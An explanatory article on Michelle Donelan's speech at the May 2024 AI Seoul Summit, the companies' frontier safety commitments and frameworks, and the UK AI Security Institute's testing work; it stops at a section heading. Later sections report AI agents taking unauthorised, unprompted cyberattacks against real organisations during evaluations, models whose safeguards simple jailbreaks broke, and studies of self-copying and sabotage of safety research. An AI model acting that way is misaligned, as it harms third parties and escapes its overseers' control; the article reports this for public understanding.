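# Michelle Donelan's address to the ministers' session of the AI Seoul Summit, May 2024

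## The summit and what Donelan said

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed the first such meeting, the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day in Seoul, Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, opened a session for ministers from around the world with a speech. She argued, both then and at the close of the summit, that governments had begun to manage the risks of AI. She cited three results: safety commitments by 16 AI companies, a network of state-backed institutes that test AI models, and a joint statement by the ministers.

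Donelan was a Conservative, a former universities minister and the first head of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had created in February 2023. The post made her responsible for AI safety and for the growth of the AI industry, and she treated the two as one job. In a speech to manufacturers in April 2024, which the speech archive UKPOL reprints, she said that with one eye on safety, "the other must always be on opportunity". A month earlier she had told a technology trade body that Britain was leading on AI safety "so that we can grip the risks to seize the opportunities", a phrase she repeated almost unchanged in Seoul.

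### What Bletchley had produced

The Bletchley summit dealt with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI at least as capable as the most advanced existing models. Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister in Donelan's department, later listed the summit's results in a House of Commons debate, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. The same countries agreed to support an independent scientific report on the risks. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body for testing advanced models. According to the chair's statement, issued by the UK government, several countries and the companies building frontier AI also agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release.

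Nobody took on a legal obligation at Bletchley. A week later, Donelan nonetheless told MPs that she was reporting "a turning point in our history" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

Her own opening speech there, which the government published as *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, was in large part a warning. She called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and said advanced AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, or help people who wanted to damage public trust, public safety or international security. She set out four kinds of risk for the morning's discussions: risks to global security, and risks from unpredictable advances, from loss of control and from the spread of the technology through society. She conceded that people disagreed about whether some of these would ever materialise, and quoted the codebreaker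 and mathematician I. J. Good on the occasional value of taking science fiction seriously. She argued that safety should not be left to "private actors alone". She ended by asking how later generations would judge the people in the room, and whether they would have done enough. She also said that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France would host another in a year.

### How the Seoul summit worked

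Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-chaired a virtual session for leaders on 21 May. Donelan and Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, co-chaired the ministers' session in person the next day at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists two topics for the ministers: action to strengthen AI safety, including the work of the new institutes, and "sustainability and resilience", which covered energy use, jobs, disinformation and bias. Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and three Korean firms as participants.

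Four texts came out of the two days.

| Date | Text | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 AI companies |
| 21 May | Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU |
| 21 May | Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science | The same leaders |
| 22 May | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU |

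The Statement of Intent, which launched the network of institutes, is an annex to the Seoul Declaration, but some accounts conflate the two. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) distinguishes between them.

The number of countries Donelan addressed is harder to establish. According to the programme, representatives of 30 would attend. Bhatti told the Commons that "more than 28 nations" had come. The official participants list, also titled *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has 20 governments. It omits eight countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Mexico, that the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists as signatories of the Ministerial Statement. China sent representatives and joined the discussion but is not among the signatories.

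### The address

The UK government published the speech on the day it was given, under the title *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Seoul Summit*. Dods Political Intelligence, a firm that monitors British politics, summarises it point by point in its *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. The Guardian's *Seoul summit showcases UK's progress on trying to make advanced AI safe* (2024) quotes several passages. The wording here comes from those two accounts.

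Donelan started with an analogy she had used at Bletchley. There she had said that governments needed "just two years" after scientists found the ozone hole over Antarctica to ratify the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against the chemicals that cause it, and that this had changed how private companies behaved. In Seoul she said the world had moved "even faster" on AI safety.

The dates do not quite support Donelan's claim that the Protocol was ratified within two years of the ozone hole's discovery. Scientists at the British Antarctic Survey published the discovery in May 1985. Governments signed the Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987. The first ratifications came in 1988, and the treaty took force in January 1989. Governments had also been arguing about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for a decade before the discovery. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs, then common in spray cans and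 refrigerators, would destroy ozone, and the United States had banned them from most aerosols in 1978.

Whether AI diplomacy moved "even faster" than the ozone negotiations depends on what is being timed. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which Donelan had called the Sputnik moment, the Bletchley Declaration took eleven months and the Seoul texts just under eighteen, which is quick for diplomacy. But the ozone treaty that governments signed in 1987 was binding and had a timetable. Each government would freeze its consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by a fifth, and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The Seoul texts had no timetable for reducing anything and no penalty for withdrawing. When the opposition pressed Bhatti in the House of Commons on whether the companies were still marking their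 own homework, he agreed that the arrangements were voluntary. If AI had followed the ozone schedule, a treaty limiting frontier AI would have come into force in the summer of 2026, but no such treaty exists.

Seoul might more generously be compared to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, under which governments promised to cooperate but not to cut anything. The Montreal Protocol grew out of that convention. Some of the regulators at Seoul seem to have seen the summit this way, since the Guardian reported that they hoped the new institutes could together create a modern Montreal Protocol. But ozone negotiators could write a schedule of cuts because customs officers could measure CFCs in tonnes. In 2024 there was no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model, so governments had nothing to freeze or halve.

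Donelan then turned from ozone to AISI, which she said had made "remarkable strides". By then it had run its first tests on models before their release and published its first results. She also gave it credit for the leaders' agreement the day before to link the world's safety institutes, which she called the "Bletchley effect" in action.

Donelan used that phrase loosely, for different effects of the Bletchley summit. In an interview the day before the speech, which Martyn Landi reported in *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024), she said Bletchley had "rocketed AI up the agenda" in many countries. In the speech, the effect was the international network of AI safety institutes. She made the boldest version of the claim in the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, where she said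 that she had announced the first institute and that other nations had answered the "call to arms" by founding their own.

The order of events supports her account. By May 2024, as Bhatti told MPs, the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU had all set up something similar, all within about six months of the Bletchley summit. It is less clear that the summit caused this. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* traces the American institute to the executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023, before the summit. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London on the day the summit opened, which suggests that the summit at least determined the timing. Lee, welcoming the same ministers, gave a broader account of how governments had come to work on AI. He named the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in the spring of 2023, and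 a UN General Assembly resolution, and he mentioned Bletchley only as the place where he had met Donelan. Bletchley probably sped up the creation of the institutes and gave them a common model, but interest in them had several sources.

Donelan next praised the company commitments, which she called "historic". The 16 signatories had promised to publish how they would measure severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within limits set in advance. She then welcomed the scientific report that governments had ordered at Bletchley, whose interim version had appeared on 17 May, five days before she spoke.

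This was the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it. He had an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN and the EU, and AISI supplied the secretariat. Bhatti was proud that the report had taken six months, when the UN's climate panel takes five to seven years over each of its reports. He also summarised the findings for MPs. Advanced AI could improve wellbeing and speed up science, but it could also help people run fraud and disinformation campaigns, and future systems might disrupt labour markets and widen inequalities of economic power. Experts disagreed about how capable AI already was and how capable it would become, and every existing method of assessing the risk of an advanced model had limitations.

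That last finding is in tension with the rest of the speech. The companies had just promised to stop at thresholds, and a threshold is only as good as the test that shows whether a model has crossed it. Donelan acknowledged the problem, calling the testing of frontier AI a "nascent science" and naming its improvement as one of the tasks ahead.

She then warned against complacency. Dods Political Intelligence's summary gives the line as "we should not rest on our laurels", while the Guardian has "must not". Her reason was the speed of AI development, which she said governments had to match to "grip the risks and seize the limitless opportunities for our public". Bhatti quoted another remark she made in Seoul, without giving the occasion, about a duty to ensure that "human wisdom keeps pace with human knowledge".

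In Seoul, Donelan again mentioned the ozone layer and stressed urgency and international cooperation, as she had at Bletchley. But neither report of the Seoul speech mentions loss of control, unaccountable power in a few hands or science fiction, all of which had featured in her account of the dangers at Bletchley. She listed achievements instead, most of them the UK's. At Bletchley she had said that safety could not be left to companies alone, while in Seoul their promises were among her best evidence of progress. Some of this shift is to be expected, because the host of the first summit had to persuade people that there was a problem and a co-host of the second had to show that the first had been worth attending. But Donelan had asked at Bletchley whether governments would have done enough, and her answer six months later consisted mostly of things that governments and companies had said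 they would do.

### Two phases

In the forward-looking part of the speech, Donelan divided the work into two phases, an idea she had explained to Landi the day before. Phase one, from Bletchley to Seoul, had raised AI on national agendas, shown British leadership, and set up a framework for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Phase two would run from Seoul to the French summit and beyond. It would add what she called "systemic safety", which meant making society safe for AI as well as making the models safe.

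In the address, Donelan said governments would "push the boundaries" of the science of testing and reduce risks outside the models by building protections into the institutions and infrastructure that AI was starting to affect. She said the UK had already begun to fund research on the second task, and on the same day she announced £8.5 million in grants for it.

By the end of the day, phase two had a third and more demanding part. In her closing statement, which the government issued with the news of the ministers' agreement, Donelan said that companies would establish thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", and that countries would work together to decide where risks become severe. Both were due before the French summit. This is the part to judge her by, because it is the only one that someone could fail to deliver by a known date, whereas anyone can claim to have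 deepened the science of testing or made society more resilient.

None of the versions included a law. Donelan was not against legislating, but she told Landi that it had to come "at the right time", that a law might be out of date by the day it was published, and that ministers first needed a grip on the risks. The summits were supposed to provide that grip. So by "gripping the risks" she meant something close to understanding them, with control coming later. The position is coherent, but it has no obvious stopping point, because a government may wait a long time to understand a technology moving this fast.

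### The election

Donelan did not get to carry out phase two. The ministers' session was due to start at 14:20 in Seoul (06:20 in London), according to Electronic Specifier. At 17:13 London time that day, when it was past one in the morning in Seoul, Sunak came out into Downing Street to announce a general election (BBC, 2024).

The Institute for Government's *General election 2024* dates the election announcement to 22 May. Dods mistakenly puts it on 23 May, after Bhatti's statement to the Commons, but the MPs who questioned Bhatti were already talking about the campaign. Parliament's session ended on 24 May, and the country voted on 4 July.

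In the debate, Chris Bryant, replying for Labour, asked what legal force the governments' risk thresholds would have in the UK, and whether companies had kept the promises they made at Bletchley. He said a Labour government would instead introduce binding rules for the most powerful frontier AI companies. They would have to report before training models above a certain capability level, test them for safety, and protect them against theft. Bhatti answered that Labour could not say what it would legislate for, and Bryant replied from his seat that he had just done so.

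Labour won the election and Donelan lost her seat. Peter Kyle took over her department and the UK's part in preparing for the French summit of February 2025. By June 2026 Liz Kendall held the post. Donelan had put the risks first, whereas Kendall said in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026) that the government was "determined to win for Britain on AI", which meant seizing the opportunities and dealing with the risks.

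## The companies' safety commitments

Of the four Seoul texts, only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the 16 companies that first accepted them. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identifies them as Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

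### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". The companies promised to manage the risks of their frontier models (paragraphs I to V), hold themselves accountable for doing so (VI) and be open about it (VII and VIII). Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025, setting out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks.

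The companies added a list of good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and helping users to recognise AI-generated audio and video. Several of them had made much the same promises to the White House in July 2023. Paragraphs I to IV were new for most of the companies.

Suppose a company is building a model that might help someone with no scientific training make a biological weapon. Under paragraph I, the company must assess that risk before it releases the model. It must also assess the risk before and during training, and consider results from outside testers or its home government, but only "as appropriate". The company runs a trial in which half the volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help and the other half use an ordinary search engine.

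Under paragraph II, the company must set a threshold at which the risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose the threshold and give examples. It sets the threshold at people with the model succeeding twice as often as people without it. Its government may influence that figure, again "as appropriate". In the trial, 20% of the group using a search engine succeed, compared with 38% of the group using the model. The ratio is 1.9, so the model passes, but with only 50 volunteers in each group, the true ratio could easily be three. The company must also monitor how close the model is to the threshold, but the text does not specify a safety margin.

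A later version of the model raises the success rate to 50%, which is over the threshold. Paragraph III requires the company to have explained how its safeguards will bring the risk down. It might train the model to refuse, filter out dangerous questions and answers, and guard the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The company then repeats the trial with the safeguards on. Under paragraph IV, it may go ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model "at all".

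That last promise is firm, without the qualifier "as appropriate". But in this example the company designed the trial, chose the threshold, picked the safeguards and judged the result. It could also have raised the threshold between the two versions, because the text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. Under paragraph VII they can withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive, and under paragraph VIII they should explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by frontier companies as the weakest in institutional design, partly because the companies define the risks and choose the tests themselves.

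The ambiguous trial result is realistic. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also produced ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, so a threshold can change what a company does even when nobody is sure that a model has crossed it.

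### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework for severe risks by December 2025. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, names six that had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The total was still twelve in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

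The Chinese companies Zhipu and 01.AI were among the first signatories of a domestic pledge, whose text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found it strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments, with promises to test for severe threats and be open about what models can do. But signing it did not lead the two companies to produce the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

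A company can also have a framework without having promised to halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each of the twelve documents contains. The table shows three of these elements alongside the scores that SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave the same companies.

| Company | SaferAI score | Thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
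|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
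| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

At the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, fewer than a third of the signatories (only six companies) had published policies containing all three elements at the core of the Seoul promise.

### How good the frameworks are

The scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the documents and two others checked all the scores.

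The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better by adopting practices already in use. This was clearest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median was 20%. Risk committees and internal audits are long-established, but most AI companies had not adopted them, or at least had not documented doing so. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices scored only 39%, which may mean that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

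Two of the findings bear directly on the Seoul text. The text requires that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check. Most of the frameworks also let the company decide whether to pause. At OpenAI, for example, the leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also concludes that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, although paragraph II of the Seoul text requires an explanation.

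Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored documents rather than conduct, so a company's score depends on how detailed its document is, however careful the company is in practice. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the safety information its framework had promised. They also checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set far too high. Because their benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, they consider low scores natural in a field this young. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

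The ranking is less reliable than the overall level of the scores. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind here, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. But no plausible change to the weights would raise the median from 18% to a good score.

### Rewriting the promise to halt

Several companies have since loosened their frameworks. xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final version without the thresholds. The final version also replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the second, allows the company to justify a release partly by how little risk the model adds to what competitors have already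 released. Stelling and colleagues note that neither company clearly explained its changes. The Seoul text requires companies to give public reasons for such changes, so this was a lapse even if the changes were sensible.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the model for many of the others. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies alter their frameworks, quotes the original clause, in which Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the third version, of 24 February 2026. That version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the more demanding safeguards are now among the recommendations.

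Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly and had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

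Anthropic has retained some conditional promises to delay. They apply if it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could replace its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. In a close race against a careless competitor, it promises no delay, though it would "strongly consider" one. A promise to halt would require the greatest sacrifice in that situation, which is arguably also when the public most needs one.

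Williams and Freund were at first negative about the change but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old promise already had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", but in October 2024, five months after Seoul, the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. Their main worries are that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

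Other critics were harsher. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

Anthropic explained itself at length, as the Seoul text requires, although *Silent Revision* found that the company's announcement did not specifically mention the removal of a promise about deleting model weights. But paragraph IV makes no exception for competition, so a company that will halt only if it is ahead, or if its competitors are also careful, is promising less than it did in Seoul. Anthropic's argument about a race may well be right, but if so, no company could safely keep the Seoul promise alone,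 and the 16 companies needed either a law or a way to hold each other to it.

### Pledges and laws

Some who welcomed the commitments in 2024 expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report that Donelan praised in Seoul, was pleased that the companies would halt dangerous models, but said that the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the pledge helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Both statements appear in the UK government's announcement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, objected to letting companies decide what was dangerous and called for regulation with "teeth".

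Donelan's answer, as she had told Landi, was to understand the risks before legislating. This is a good argument against writing the thresholds into statute, since in 2026 Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds it had written. It is a weaker argument against a law that requires companies to publish and obey their own rules, which is the approach legislators elsewhere took.

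METR quotes California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, as requiring large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, including the thresholds they use. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

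New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which addresses the Seoul arrangement's most obvious gap, its lack of an auditor. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

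In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can comply by following a code of practice, under which developers of the riskiest models must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, though the public will not necessarily be able to read it. The framework must set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Mistral and IBM, which had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, signed the code, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

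The voluntary pledges did make these laws easier to write. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, and Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes. This partly supports Donelan's view that pledges could come before legislation. But the laws were passed outside Britain, by legislators who did not wait until they understood the risks.

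Governments have also continued to collect pledges. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call, promising mechanisms for shutting AI systems down. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In December, several leading developers accepted ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

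Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July repeated the intention, but the government had not introduced a bill by early December 2026, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, has indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Donelan wanted to understand the risks before legislating, and waiting for other countries to agree could take just as long.

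## The AI safety institutes and systemic safety

The companies that signed in Seoul mostly judge their own models, so Donelan's claim that governments were getting a grip on the risks depended heavily on AISI. The UK government has since renamed it the AI Security Institute.

AISI had made the "remarkable strides" that Donelan claimed for it, at least compared with a year earlier. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast their technology was advancing. When Ian Hogarth, the institute's future chair, arrived in June 2023, Donelan's department had one AI researcher. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that the institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had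 more than 30 by 20 May, two days before Donelan spoke, as Hogarth reported in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The government had given it £100 million in initial funding, and its advisers included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

AISI tested models before their release and had published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. It had agreed to work with the American institute on testing and standards, and Donelan had just announced a partnership with Canada's. She had also announced an office in San Francisco, AISI's first abroad. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* reported that it would open that summer with a technical team under a research director. AISI wanted to be near the big AI companies, work more closely with the Americans and recruit people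 who would not move to London.

### What AISI found in five models

AISI published its first full test results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, on the same day as the progress report. It had tested five publicly available models, which it identified only by colours.

AISI tested cyber security skills with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to solve a technical problem to find a piece of text. The best models solved more than half of the 83 puzzles written for high-school students but made little progress on the 12 for university students. AISI worried that the models might have seen the answers in training, so its experts wrote ten new puzzles, and the models did about as well on those.

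AISI asked the models more than 600 chemistry and biology questions and compared their answers with those of people who had PhDs or relevant work experience. Most of the models did about as well as these experts, who could search the web and take up to an hour on each question. But the comparison used few experts, with only two for basic biology and three each for advanced chemistry and laboratory automation. Answering questions is also easier than carrying out an experiment, and AISI said it would test planning and practical help next.

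The models were much weaker at long tasks. Two of them completed 20% to 40% of tasks that would take a skilled software engineer less than an hour, but no model completed any of the tasks that could take a person more than four hours. The models often planned well, then failed to check their work or correct early mistakes.

The results on safeguards were the most awkward for the summit, because 16 companies promised to rely on such safeguards the day after AISI published them. Simple attacks overcame the safeguards of every model AISI tried, and some models gave harmful answers without any attack.

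AISI warned that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". Donelan was less careful when she said, in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, issued on the day of her speech, that evaluation systems for AI models were "now in place". In the speech itself, she more accurately described the field as a nascent science.

### From safety to security

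On 14 February 2025, three days after the French summit ended, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle, Donelan's successor, told Parliament in a letter that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the government could not ignore them, although the new name might suggest an interest only in people who misuse AI.

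AISI's later work supports what Kyle said. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications, includes studies of whether models can copy themselves, whether they would sabotage safety research, how they persuade people and whether chatbots misinform voters. Apart from bias, AISI seems to have dropped few, if any, subjects when it changed its name.

In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models, AISI published its first report on trends. The table lists those findings beside the results from May 2024. AISI used different tasks each time, so the table indicates what level the models had reached but doesn't measure how fast they improved.

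| Area | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Solved school-level puzzles, struggled with university-level ones | First completion of an expert-level task |
| Chemistry and biology | Most models about level with experts | Models ahead of PhD-level experts |
| Software tasks | At best 20–40% of tasks under an hour | Over 40% of hour-long tasks |
| Safeguards | Simple attacks worked on every model tried | Still breakable in every model, but with far more effort |

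The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives AISI's figures for apprentice-level cyber tasks, on which AI models' success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts their success rate on hour-long software tasks at under 5% in late 2023. MLex (2025) reported that AISI's testers needed 40 times as long as before to break the models' safeguards, although they still succeeded every time.

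In 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during an AISI cyber evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. AISI had turned some safety filters off and given the agents access to the open internet. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no real-world harm. It disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests and later published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. That response was creditable, but the body Donelan had offered as a safeguard had briefly lost control of the models it was testing.

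Ministers have continued to fund AISI. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

### Testing without a veto

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. It can test a model, report its findings to the developer and ministers, and publish them, but it has no power to stop a release or legally compel a company to hand over a model. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, thought this was not enough. She told the Guardian that the world needed institutions able to "draw the line from the perspective of the people affected".

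Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, answered this kind of criticism by arguing that public embarrassment pushes companies to act. He told The Guardian that just setting up a working institute had put Britain "a hundred miles" further along the road to safe AI than the world had been two years before. He urged governments to give the institutes enough money and technical staff to produce their own evidence.

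Embarrassment can only influence developers if people know whose model did badly. In May 2024 they did not, because AISI had replaced the models' names with colours and sent its detailed findings only to the developers. Clark's argument is stronger now than when he made it, because AISI has become much bolder. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

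But AISI also depends on the company for access to the model. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Three months later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The leader of the Liberal Democrats, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This caused some embarrassment, though it came from a newspaper and an MP rather than a test. Because AISI needs companies to grant it access, it also has a reason to stay on good terms with them, whether or not this affects what it publishes.

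On 7 September 2026, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew.

AISI can at least be blunt with ministers. At the end of November 2026, de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on AISI's website. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Two and a half years after Seoul,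 the institute understood the risks far better, but it still could not tell the government that anyone had them under control.

### The network of institutes

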